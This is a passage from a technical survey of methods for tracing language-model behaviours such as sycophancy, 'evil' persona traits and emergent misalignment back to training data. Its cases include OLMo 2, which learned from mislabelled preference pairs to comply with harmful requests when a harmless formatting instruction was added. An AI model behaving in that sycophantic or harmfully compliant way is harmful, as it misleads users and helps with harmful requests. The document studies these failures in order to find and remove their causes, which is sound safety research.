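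The third simplification replaces −g with the activation difference a(p, r) − a(p, r′), which turns the score into the projection difference. Kowal's team argue that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large gap between the activations for the model's own response and those for the training response. This heuristic is plausible but does not follow from the calculus. The vector −g is the direction in which the activation would move to make the tokens of r more probable, whereas the activation difference compares the activations the model computes when given each finished text as input.

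The two would be equal if training minimised half the squared distance between the activation for the model's own response, a′, and the activation for the training response, a, because the negative gradient with respect to a′ would then be a − a′. Language models are instead trained to predict tokens. The two still agree on average if the training responses are ones that the model itself would have written. Both then average to zero, because the data gives the model no consistent push in any direction. Outside that case, the size of the error is unknown. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) makes the general objection that scores based on representations, though they take little compute, do not follow how the model is actually optimised.

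The last simplification drops the model's own response. This leaves v · a(p, r), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. Without the model's own response as a baseline, an example can score highly because of its topic, or because the model already behaves that way. Suppose a training response about crime has a projection of 8 and the model's own response has 7, while a training response about cooking has 5 and the model's own has 1. The vector filter ranks the crime example first, but the projection difference ranks the cooking example first, with a difference of 4 compared to 1.

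The baseline may explain why projection difference beat Concept Influence for sycophancy on two of Qwen's four datasets. The original model was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5 out of 100, and Kowal's team suggest that comparing against its own responses helped identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

### Speed and accuracy

Kowal's team timed the four methods on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset:

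| Method | Main computation for each training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Activations for the training response | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, plus generating the model's own response | 142 |
| Influence function | Gradient | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient | 1,170 |

The figures for the gradient methods leave out the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter, 39 hours with projection difference and 13.5 days with Concept Influence.

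The scores that take little compute worked best when the fine-tuning data resembled the trait. For the "evil" trait, they beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples are openly harmful. On school mathematics with mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. In one of those examples, the solution doubles a number that the problem says to halve. This answer probably has little projection on an "evil" direction, whether or not training on it makes the model worse. Any effect would have to come through parameters that mathematics shares with other conversations, and M contains that information.

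The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best on real conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which about 2 to 3% is toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to about 2.3 out of 100. They then trained only on the examples that each method ranked as safest. With the vector filter, 5% of the data matched the full dataset's capability score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. This was the best result for any method and any amount of data.

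The result is useful for someone who wants a smaller and safer dataset, but it is a weak test of the ranking. When about 97% of the data is harmless, a method that keeps 5% only has to avoid the worst few per cent. Training on any 5% of the data would also tend to leave a model closer to its starting score of 0.5. All the "evil" scores lie within the bottom three points of the scale, so a few replies could account for much of the difference.

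Studies of selecting data for capability differ on whether representations or gradients work better. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared several ways to pick 10,000 training examples for a task. The best overall was RDS+, which compares a model's internal representations of the candidates with those of examples from the task. RDS+ improved when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples, while several other methods got worse. LESS, which ranks examples by how well their gradients align with those of target examples, needed too much compute to run on the larger pool. *ICONS* (2025) favours gradients for data that pairs images with text. On that data, representation scores often picked repeated images or instructions, which did not help the model generalise.

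### The same score for different training runs

A projection score depends only on the data and the original model, so it stays the same however developers then train. The effect of the data can change a great deal. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe advice or sycophancy in one domain, then measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other domains. When they trained all the layers, the two rates followed roughly the same line for every model, learning rate and length of training. (The line is straight on a probit scale, which stretches out rates near 0 and 100%.)

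The slope depended on which layers Mukherjee's team trained. After training on unsafe medical advice, the slope for unsafe DIY advice was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. So once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, that behaviour spread less if only the last layers had been updated. The projection difference would be the same in both cases. In the derivation, the choice of layers determines which parameters enter J_x and J_z, and setting M to the identity removes both J_x and J_z.

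The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. Models became about as sycophantic in new domains as in the one they were trained on. Leaving the choice of layers out of the score therefore matters less for sycophancy than for unsafe advice.

The fine-tuning method may also matter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that, when a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on insecure code, LoRA moved it along a direction for a misaligned persona but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread about equally under the two methods in a 14-billion-parameter model, with slopes that differed by at most 0.13. The two studies used different models and data, so their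 results do not conflict directly. They leave open the possibility that a model can acquire much the same behaviour without moving along the direction that a projection score measures.

Activation scores also require access to the model's weights. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the effects of fine-tuning from the text of the data. An LLM investigates the dataset and rates how coherently and broadly the data pushes a model towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the failure occurs across other training runs and how prone the model already is to it. On new models and new datasets, the forecasts ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't about 80% of the time. Leading LLMs that forecast directly did so 48 to 65% of the time. Models trained on real conversations filtered with the help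 of these ratings chose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations.

### Preference data for OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied a flaw that arose by accident in OLMo 2, unlike the flaws that researchers deliberately put in the datasets for emergent misalignment. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its preference training used DPO on 378,341 pairs of responses. To make each pair, the developers sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

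Xiao and Aranguri clustered activations and noticed that preference training had introduced a new behaviour. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, though it rarely complied without one. They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from the 7-billion-parameter version, and it responded harmfully 7.63% of the time. Before preference training, it almost never did.

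Their ranking compares two kinds of vector, both computed with the checkpoint from before preference training. The datapoint vector for a pair is the average activation over the accepted response minus the average over the rejected one. The behaviour vector for a test prompt is the average activation over a harmful response from the later checkpoint minus the average over a harmless response from the earlier one. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors for 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, then ranked all the pairs by their datapoint vectors' cosine similarity to this average.

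The datapoint vector is a projection difference that uses the rejected response in place of the model's own response. Replacing a gradient with a difference is easier to justify here, because the gradient of the DPO loss is already a difference between two terms, one for each response, and at the start of training it weights every pair equally. But the method still uses activations instead of gradients and still omits M. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the datapoint vector, so a pair of nearly identical responses can score as highly as a pair of very different ones.

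Xiao and Aranguri chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, which avoids using a direction that the model represents but does not use. Adding the vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations at layer 20 raised its rate of harmful responses to prompts with a formatting instruction from 0% to 29%, but had little effect on its responses to harmful requests alone.

They then changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the whole of preference training from the earlier checkpoint. In some runs they removed the pairs, and in others they switched the accepted and rejected labels. Many of the top pairs did have their labels the wrong way round, with a refusal as the rejected response and compliance with a harmful request as the accepted one. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with LESS, using the same 150 prompts, and with an LLM judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted response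 was than the rejected one. They also tried a "vector bank", which scores each pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 behaviour vectors instead of its similarity to their average. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, from a starting point of 7.63%:

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
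|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Vector bank | 4.98 | 5.86 | 4.52 | 6.52 | 6.34 | 1.77 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

With the average behaviour vector, removing 30,000 pairs (about 8% of the data) cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. These were the lowest rates of harmful responses reached by removal and by switching. The model was retrained each time, so these results are much stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between projections and behaviour would be.

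The activation ranking did worse than the other two methods when only the top 3,000 pairs were removed. Ranking by the average behaviour vector lowered the rate to 5.13%, compared with 3.48% for the LLM judge and 3.75% for LESS. A fairly small number of pairs therefore seems to cause much of the behaviour, and the judge and LESS put more of those pairs in their first 3,000. A developer willing to lose 8% of the data might prefer the activation ranking, while one who wants to inspect a short list of suspect pairs would do better with the judge.

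Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts that activations and LESS both need. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled 100 responses to each from each checkpoint, with and without the formatting instruction. An LLM had to rate all 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the preference data contains. Activations are still cheaper than LESS, but the judge does not need these prompts and may be cheaper overall for someone who investigates a single behaviour.

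### Why activations might scale better

When Xiao and Aranguri used LESS to choose which pairs to remove, the harmful response rate fell after they removed 12,000 but rose again when they removed 30,000. It kept falling when they used the average behaviour vector instead. They suggest that gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to an example locally, which becomes a noisy measure for examples less similar to the target. They think activations capture an example's meaning, which stays informative further down the ranking.

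The results for LESS do not fit this explanation well. If the pairs that LESS ranked between 12,000 and 30,000 were mostly noise, removing them would have had little effect, as with random pairs, and the rate would have stayed near 3.1%. Instead, it rose to 5.78%. To cause that rise, many of the extra pairs would need to be ones that taught the model to refuse. Switching their labels should then have raised the rate even more, since it would have taught the model to comply. But when Xiao and Aranguri switched the labels of the top 30,000 pairs under LESS, the rate was 2.51%, slightly lower than when they switched the top 12,000.

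Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. This may be because contradictory labels weaken preference training in general and leave the model closer to the earlier checkpoint, which almost never showed the behaviour. This general effect might have offset some of the harm from switching good labels, and it might also explain part of the drop to 1.66% achieved with the activation ranking.

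Variation between training runs is another possible explanation. The published confidence intervals cover differences between test prompts but not between runs, and each figure seems to come from a single retrained model. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67 to 8.18%, a wider spread than those intervals imply. The rise for LESS, from 3.10 to 5.78%, is larger than this spread, but it is only one comparison.

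The vector bank is a more direct test, because it uses the same activations as the average behaviour vector. If activations were enough to make a ranking scale well, removing more pairs should have helped here too, but the rate went from 4.98% to 5.86% and then to 4.52%. The two methods differ in how they combine the 150 behaviour vectors. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each prompt, such as its topic, while the vector bank takes the maximum, which can give a pair a high score for resembling just one prompt. Averaging may therefore explain more of the good scaling than the choice of activations over gradients. When Xiao and Aranguri switched labels, though, the two methods gave almost the same results.

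Other research does support the idea that gradients are sensitive to things other than meaning. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) reworded examples without changing their content and found that the gradients of the versions were widely scattered. The gradients were closer together when they came from selected layers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) argues that gradient methods may succeed partly because examples with relevant content also tend to have the right answer format. Its experiments covered five question-answering benchmarks, but a similar problem could affect preference data. Refusals often have similar wording, so LESS might favour pairs whose rejected response contains a refusal, even when the request was harmless.

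However, noise in individual scores does not necessarily make a large selection worse. *LESSER* (2026) ranks training data with gradients from only the model's output layer, which take much less compute than full gradients. The two kinds of gradient agreed only weakly on single examples, but the output-layer gradients still selected good batches because the gradients of the selected examples, taken together, pointed in similar directions. If errors cancel out in this way, noisy scores should do more harm in a list of 3,000 examples than in one of 30,000, which is the opposite of what Xiao and Aranguri propose.

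The behaviour in the OLMo 2 experiment also had an unusually clear source, since many of the responsible pairs were mislabelled. Sycophancy seems to be harder to trace and remove. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through the preference data that probe-based attribution could not filter it out without removing much of the dataset.

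## Attributing behaviour to groups of training examples

The retraining experiments described so far mostly changed many examples at once, although the methods had scored each example separately. Another approach is to score a whole group, such as all the responses from one source model or all the examples on one topic. Removing a large group can change behaviour enough for an evaluation to detect, so researchers can check the group's effect by retraining without it. But a group's effect is harder to predict from gradients than a single example's, and someone has to choose the groups.

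### The exact effect and the summed estimate

The leave-group-out effect of a group S is the change in f when developers retrain without it:

effect of removing S = f(θ trained without S) − f(θ trained on everything)

This takes at least one training run per group. The usual shortcut adds up the influence scores of the group's members. The weight of −1/N for a removed example cancels the minus sign in the influence formula:

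estimated effect = (1/N) · sum over z in S of ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

A model with a single parameter shows how this estimate goes wrong. Suppose it is trained on 1,000 replies, each marked 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. With squared error as the loss, the parameter settles at the mean of the marks, which is 0.30 if 300 replies flatter. One supplier wrote 200 of the replies, and 160 of those flatter, so the mean mark for that supplier's replies is 0.80.

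If a group contains k of the n points, removing it changes the overall mean by

exact change = k × (overall mean − group mean) / (n − k)

In the summed estimate, each example's gradient is the parameter minus the example's mark, and the curvature is 1. This gives

estimated change = k × (overall mean − group mean) / n

Without the supplier's replies, 140 of the remaining 800 contain flattery, so the parameter falls to 0.175. The exact change is −0.125, but the estimate is −0.10.

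The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, a fifth of which comes from this group. Removing the group also removes its curvature, so the parameter moves further than estimated. For groups of equal size k, the actual change is always n / (n − k) times the estimate, so the estimate still ranks them correctly. It can misorder groups of different sizes. Suppose that 500 of the replies, including some from this supplier, concern the user's own work and have a mean of 0.49. Their estimate is −0.095, slightly smaller in magnitude than the supplier's −0.10, but removing them would change the parameter by −0.19.

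### How well the sum tracks real effects

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sum on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. They used five datasets, with tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, which ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Some groups were random. They designed the others to make the estimate fail, by grouping similar examples whose removal should change the model a lot. The examples in these groups shared a feature value, belonged to the same cluster of inputs or gradients, or had high influence on the same test point.

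The estimates were often far from the real effects, but they ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The estimates were usually too small, as in the example of the mean, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test point.

Koh's team then explained much of the error with a more accurate approximation, the Newton step, which uses the curvature of only the examples that remain. It gives exactly −0.125 for the supplier, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. In the special case where a group consists of identical copies of one example, the two estimates have a simple relationship:

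Newton estimate = summed estimate / (1 − s)

Here s is roughly the fraction of the curvature in the copies' direction that comes from the copies. In the example of the mean, s is 0.2, so the correction factor is 1.25. If s is 0.9, the Newton estimate is ten times the sum.

The sum is therefore least accurate when a group has few substitutes elsewhere in the data. Each member looks unimportant because the others would make up for its absence, but if the whole group were removed, little would be left to replace it. If one supplier wrote nearly every reply to users who ask for feedback on their own work, the sum could badly underestimate the supplier's effect on those conversations. Koh's team used the same reasoning to build artificial datasets on which the sum ranked groups badly. In one, some of the estimates had the wrong sign. They could not fully explain why the sum worked so much better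 on real datasets.

They also tried groups that arise naturally. One dataset came from labelling functions, which are rules that automatically label any text they apply to. A rule's influence depended on how many texts it labelled but not on how often it was right. This was partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a rule's examples changed the balance between the two classes. In another dataset, crowdworkers had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict the worker's influence. Workers whose examples improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others, so a group's score depends on the choice of f, just as a single example's does.

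### Scoring groups without scoring their members

Adding up the scores of a group's members still requires a gradient for every example. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, avoided this by computing one gradient for each group. The gradient of a group's total loss equals the sum of its members' gradients, so with exact influence functions this reduces computation without changing the group's score. They adapted TRAK and another gradient method in the same way. They report speedups of up to 10 to 50 times in tests on tabular data, images and text, with models no larger than BERT, an early language model. Larger groups make the method faster but less faithful, and developers can no longer see which members of a group matter.

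Ley's team also give a more basic reason to score groups. Many training algorithms are stable, meaning that removing one example among billions barely changes the result, and differential privacy guarantees this by design. For such algorithms, every example's leave-one-out influence is close to zero. Removing a group can still have a measurable effect, and measuring it by exact retraining takes only one run per group plus one on the full data, or somewhat more to average out randomness.

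*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* learns to score groups from the results of retraining. The paper fine-tunes a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, then trains a small text encoder to predict which of two subsets gives a lower loss on a test example. The encoder gives more weight to training examples that are strongly related to the test example, so a group's score is not a plain sum over its examples. On four datasets that the encoder was not trained on, its scores have an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the actual results, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method. Both figures are low, perhaps partly because random subsets differ from each other only by chance.

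### Correcting the sum

The summed estimate makes two straight-line approximations. It assumes that the parameters shift in proportion to the weight removed, and that f changes in proportion to the shift. In the example of the mean, f is the parameter itself, so all the error comes from the estimated shift. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead correct the way f responds to the shift. Let u(z) = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), let u_S be the sum of u(z) over the group, and let H_f be the matrix of second derivatives of f. Their estimate is

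estimated effect = (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · u_S + (1/2N²) · u_Sᵀ · H_f · u_S

The added term is a sum over pairs of examples, where each pair a and b contributes u(a)ᵀ · H_f · u(b). If f is a loss that curves upwards, this contribution is positive when the two examples shift the parameters in similar directions and negative when they shift them in opposing directions. When developers add near-duplicates to lower f, the benefit predicted by the plain sum grows in proportion to the number of near-duplicates, but the added term grows with the square of that number and reduces the predicted benefit. For classifiers, Heo's team show that similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels help more together than separately.

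They compared the estimate with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, and deliberately chose groups of similar examples. The plain sum ranked groups well in one case, but its correlation with the real effects was near zero in the harder ones, so the high correlations for logistic regression do not always hold for neural networks. Adding the pairwise term gave the best ranking in all six cases and raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

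Heo's team also used the pairwise term to select instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. They picked 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, one at a time, and penalised each candidate for overlapping with those already chosen. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the fine-tuned model scored 52.7%, compared with 19.4% for selection by plain influence and 46.8% for random selection. Two methods based on text representations scored higher on GSM8K, but the pairwise method came first on five of the seven tasks. This shows that overlap matters when developers choose data for language models. The experiment did not test whether the estimate can predict the effect of removing a group of examples that causes sycophancy.

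The sum also hides differences within a group, a weakness that Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) study in *Groups Don't Move as One*. A total near zero can come from a thousand examples that do almost nothing, or from 500 that strongly encourage sycophancy and 500 that strongly discourage it. They show that the summed estimate is equivalent to replacing each member's effect with the group's average, and they measure what this leaves out as half the variance of the members' influence scores. Estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with more variance.

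Their method splits a group into a few clusters of examples with similar gradients and adds up the influence within each cluster. These totals still sum to the original estimate. The method then weights each total separately to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. In the example of the mean, this corrects the estimated shift from −0.10 to −0.125.

The two corrections address different errors, so either can make an estimate worse when used alone. The table applies them to the removal of the supplier. The last two rows take f to be half the squared error on a new reply:

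| Quantity f | Plain sum | With pairwise term | With curvature correction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parameter itself | −0.1000 | −0.1000 | −0.1250 | −0.1250 |
| Loss on a reply that does not flatter | −0.0300 | −0.0250 | −0.0375 | −0.0297 |
| Loss on a reply that flatters | 0.0700 | 0.0750 | 0.0875 | 0.0953 |

For the reply that does not flatter, the plain sum is almost exact because its two errors nearly cancel. Correcting both errors would make every row exact, but this is difficult in neural networks. When Heo's team added an older correction for the parameter shift to their own estimate, the ranking barely changed or became much worse.

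Choi's team tested their method on logistic regression and two small image networks. For logistic regression, using two clusters instead of one raised the share of variance that the estimate explained (R²) from 0.891 to 0.945. For the networks, where R² was already 0.965 and 0.993 with one cluster, the gain was at most 0.01. The removed groups were random, which is the easiest case for a summed estimate. Like Grosse and colleagues, the team compared the estimates with the model's local response, not with the results of retraining. It is unclear how much the method would help with a coherent group in a language model.

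### Removing source models from OLMo 2's preference data

Developers can also skip the estimate and remove a group. Xiao and Aranguri did this in OLMo 2's preference data, whose responses came from 20 language models. After ranking the preference pairs, they calculated what share of each source model's accepted responses appeared among the top 3,000 pairs. They took the four models with the highest shares, removed every pair in which either response came from one of them, and repeated the preference training. The model's rate of harmful responses had been 7.63%:

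| Ranking used to choose the four models | Accepted responses by those models | Harmful responses after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector bank | 92,622 | 1.17 |
| Average behaviour vector | 99,004 | 2.33 |
| LLM judge | 32,099 | 3.03 |
| LESS | 49,159 | 3.28 |

The vector bank's reduction of 85% is larger than any that Xiao and Aranguri achieved by removing or switching individually ranked pairs, but this intervention removed far more data. Xiao and Aranguri do not report how many pairs it removed. The four models wrote the accepted response in 24% of the 378,341 pairs. Since they were four of the 20 models, they may also have written about a fifth of the rejected responses. If so, the intervention removed around 40% of the dataset, compared with 8% for the largest removal based on individual scores.

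A fair comparison would remove four random source models, or the same number of random pairs, but Xiao and Aranguri report neither. Removing 30,000 random pairs had left the rate at 6.67%, but that is weak evidence about the effect of removing perhaps 150,000. The harmful behaviour appeared gradually during preference training, so a much shorter run might produce less of it whichever pairs were missing. However, the smaller dataset was still large enough to provide the full improvement in mathematics. The retrained model scored 74.2% on GSM8K, compared with 72.5% after the original preference training and 53.8% before it.

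The vector bank and the LLM judge each picked four source models, with none in common. Removing the vector bank's four lowered the rate by 6.5 percentage points, and removing the judge's four lowered it by 4.6. Together that is 11.1 points, more than the starting rate of 7.63%. The two removals overlap because some pairs contain a response from each set. The behaviour may also depend on both sets together, or each removal may include a general effect of training on less data. In any of these cases, adding up such reductions would be the wrong way to divide responsibility between source models.

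Removing a source is also imprecise. Of the 92,622 accepted responses by the vector bank's four models, only 1,130 (about 1.2%) were in the bank's top 3,000 pairs, compared with an average of 0.8% across the dataset. Nearly all the discarded pairs showed no particular sign of causing the problem. Developers who have plenty of data and can easily stop using a source model might accept this, but someone who wants to keep those models' good responses would do better to rank individual pairs.

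### Topics, activation clusters and SAE features

Grouping examples by source is convenient because developers often have a record of where each example came from. Topics are easy to name, but grouping by topic can be a poor way to isolate a disposition. An honest review of a poem and a flattering one have the same topic, so their effects on sycophancy may cancel in the group's total. Grouping by activations can separate the two reviews if the model represents them differently.

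Xiao and Aranguri compared preference pairs with prompts on which training had changed the model's response, then clustered the pairs by which changes they resembled. One cluster contained the mislabelled pairs about harmful requests, and another contained correctly labelled pairs about similar requests. Other clusters concerned bold text and wordy replies to greetings. The same kinds of cluster appeared when they repeated the analysis on new random samples, although they identified the clusters by reading them. They did not retrain the model with a whole cluster removed, so the effect of a cluster as a group remains unmeasured.

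Kowal and colleagues retrained after removing groups of examples, which they defined with SAE features. They passed the misaligned opinions dataset through a Gemma model and used an existing SAE to find which features were active on each example. The examples that activated a given feature formed one group, so an example could belong to several groups. They added up the influence scores in each group and removed groups, starting with the highest total, until they had removed a chosen share of the data.

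The fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B, but the SAE came from Gemma, so it revealed nothing about how Qwen works internally. Kowal's team used it only to sort the data by content, and chose it for convenience without claiming that it was the best way to do so. The influence scores came from Qwen. Because the groups don't depend on Qwen, researchers could use them to compare several models. But a Gemma feature for conspiracy theories does not show that Qwen has one, or that Qwen became misaligned through it.

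Removing or training on the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than doing the same with the groups ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The gap was largest with 25 to 80% of the data removed. The top 20% of features covered about 70% of the examples under Concept Influence and about 50% under influence functions. Concept Influence also identified misaligned examples more accurately once more than half of the data had been removed.

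This experiment compares two ways of scoring the same groups, so it does not show that grouping by feature works better than ranking single examples. Showing that would require removing the same number of examples by their individual scores. The totals also favour features that are active on many examples, and Kowal's team tested only one dataset. They suggest that removing coherent groups may be more robust than removing single examples, but leave this to future work.

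### The answer depends on how the groups are drawn

The same data can produce opposite conclusions under different groupings. Suppose two suppliers each wrote 500 replies, and 150 of each supplier's replies flatter the user. In the one-number model, removing either supplier's replies leaves the parameter at 0.30, so neither supplier seems to matter. The same replies can also be grouped by prompt. Of the 1,000 replies, 250 respond to users who asked for feedback on their own work, and 240 of those flatter the user, compared with 60 of the other 750. Removing the feedback replies lowers the parameter to 0.08.

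Splitting a group also makes it look less important. The supplier whose removal changed the parameter by −0.125 could deliver the same 200 replies in ten batches, each with 16 flattering replies. Removing any one batch would then change the parameter by only about −0.01. If regulators or customers use group scores to assign responsibility or payment, a supplier that wanted to avoid blame could therefore report its data in small batches.

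Both results are still correct, because they estimate the effects of removing different data. The right group depends on the decision a developer has to make. It is the supplier's data if they are deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract, and the replies to requests for feedback if they are deciding whether to rewrite those replies. The result should describe an intervention, such as "removing this supplier's data would lower sycophancy by 12.5 points", instead of calling the supplier responsible. Fixing the groups before computing the scores also makes it harder to choose a grouping because it gives a preferred answer. Combining groupings helps too, for example by checking each supplier's replies to each kind of prompt.

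This reply works less well when two groups can substitute for each other. If each of two suppliers alone provides enough examples to teach the model to flatter, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle this by averaging a group's effect over every combination of the other groups. Four groups give only 16 combinations to train on, but OLMo 2's 20 source models give more than a million, so researchers would have to sample some of them or estimate the effects.

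Grouping examples within a dataset also cannot reveal a cause that affects every group equally. In OLMo 2's preference data, GPT-4o graded all the responses, and many of the harmful pairs arose because it graded compliance above refusal. Removing the source models that often complied reduces the number of such pairs, but correcting the grading may be better. To measure the grader's effect, developers would have to grade the same responses another way and retrain the model.

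## Finding shared causes without naming a behaviour first

The methods described so far need someone to name a behaviour or define groups of data in advance, so they can miss dispositions that nobody suspects. Other methods search the training data for patterns that many examples share. People or language models then read some of those examples and describe each pattern.

Finding a pattern in the data does not show that the model learned a disposition from it, because the rest of the data may outweigh the pattern, or the model may have behaved that way before training. Showing that the pattern changed the model takes different evidence.

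### Directions that many gradients share

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for patterns in the gradients of training examples. If a thousand arithmetic examples push the parameters in similar directions, an influence function gives each one a small score. Rosser's method is designed to recover the direction those examples share.

It starts by computing the loss gradient g of each training example in the fine-tuned model. It then corrects these gradients for curvature with EK-FAC. In each block of parameters, it keeps only the part of g that lies along the top principal directions, and divides each coordinate by the square root of the curvature λ in that direction plus a small constant ε:

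ĝ = Qᵀg / √(λ + ε)

The columns of Q are the directions that it keeps. Without this correction, the directions with the highest curvature would dominate everything that follows. The square root also gives the result a simple meaning, because the dot product of two corrected gradients is approximately

ĝ_a · ĝ_b ≈ g_aᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_b

Apart from the sign, this is the influence of example a on the model's loss on example b. So if two examples have similar corrected gradients, training on either should help the model with the other.

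The third step scales every corrected gradient to length 1 and applies sparse dictionary learning, which does for gradients what an SAE does for activations. It learns a set of directions, called atoms, such that each gradient is approximately a sum of a few of them:

ĝ_i ≈ sum over j of α_ij · d_j

Here d_j is an atom, and most of the coefficients α_ij are zero. A request for a list of healthy snacks might activate one atom for brainstorming and another for bulleted lists.

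Next, the method gives each atom a coherence score, which is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of original gradients from the 20 examples that activate the atom most. Using the original gradients makes it less likely that a high score is an artefact of the projection. The last step reverses the projection to turn the atom into a change to all the trainable parameters. Developers can add this change to the model or subtract it.

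Influence functions require a new set of scores for each behaviour, but this method produces all its atoms at once. In Rosser's test, that took about 25 minutes, mostly on ordinary processors.

For that test, Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, already an instruction-following model, on 5,000 instructions and responses. The training used LoRA with 2.2 million trainable parameters, and the projection reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers. Of the 500 atoms, only 5 had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the others to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms captured short factual answers, grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories.

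Atoms captured the kind of task or the format of the answer, not the topic. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms. Grammar correction appeared in three of the 50 most coherent atoms and code generation in five. Two atoms captured a habit of replying "Please provide the input" to incomplete instructions. Rosser calls this refusal, but it is unrelated to harmful requests.

None of the 50 atoms that Rosser describes resembles sycophancy. The data was a general mix of tasks, so it may have contained little sycophancy. But the method could also have trouble with dispositions that appear across many tasks. The gradients for a flattering code review and a flattering comment on a poem probably differ a great deal because their subjects differ. An atom for flattery would then get a low coherence score even if it captured a real disposition, since coherence favours sets of nearly identical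 examples.

The gradients also come from the model after fine-tuning. They show how another step on each example would change the model, which can differ from how the example changed it during training. If the model has already learned an example well, the example's gradient is small, but scaling every gradient to length 1 gives it as much weight as any other.

### Steering with an atom

Rosser then tested whether changing the parameters along an atom changes the model's behaviour. For each of five atoms, Rosser tried five sizes of change in both directions on 100 prompts, of which about 60 invited the behaviour. Simple text patterns, such as two or more lines that start with a bullet, detected whether a response showed it. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings:

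| Behaviour | Coherence of the atom | Rate without steering (%) | Highest rate (%) | Lowest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The increase in bulleted lists, from 33% to 94%, is far too large to be due to chance. The smaller increases are less certain, because each is the best of ten settings on only 100 prompts. Coherence did not predict how well steering worked. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five and the largest effect, although five atoms are too few to show a general relationship.

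Rosser concludes that suppressing a behaviour is easier than amplifying it, and writes that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but code fell only to 28%. The other decreases are hard to interpret because a damaged model would also stop producing bullets or yes/no answers. With large changes, the model steered along the yes/no atom became incoherent, and the model that had asked for missing input replied only "Okay." Rosser does not report results for steering with random directions of the same size, which would show how much of the decrease comes from general damage.

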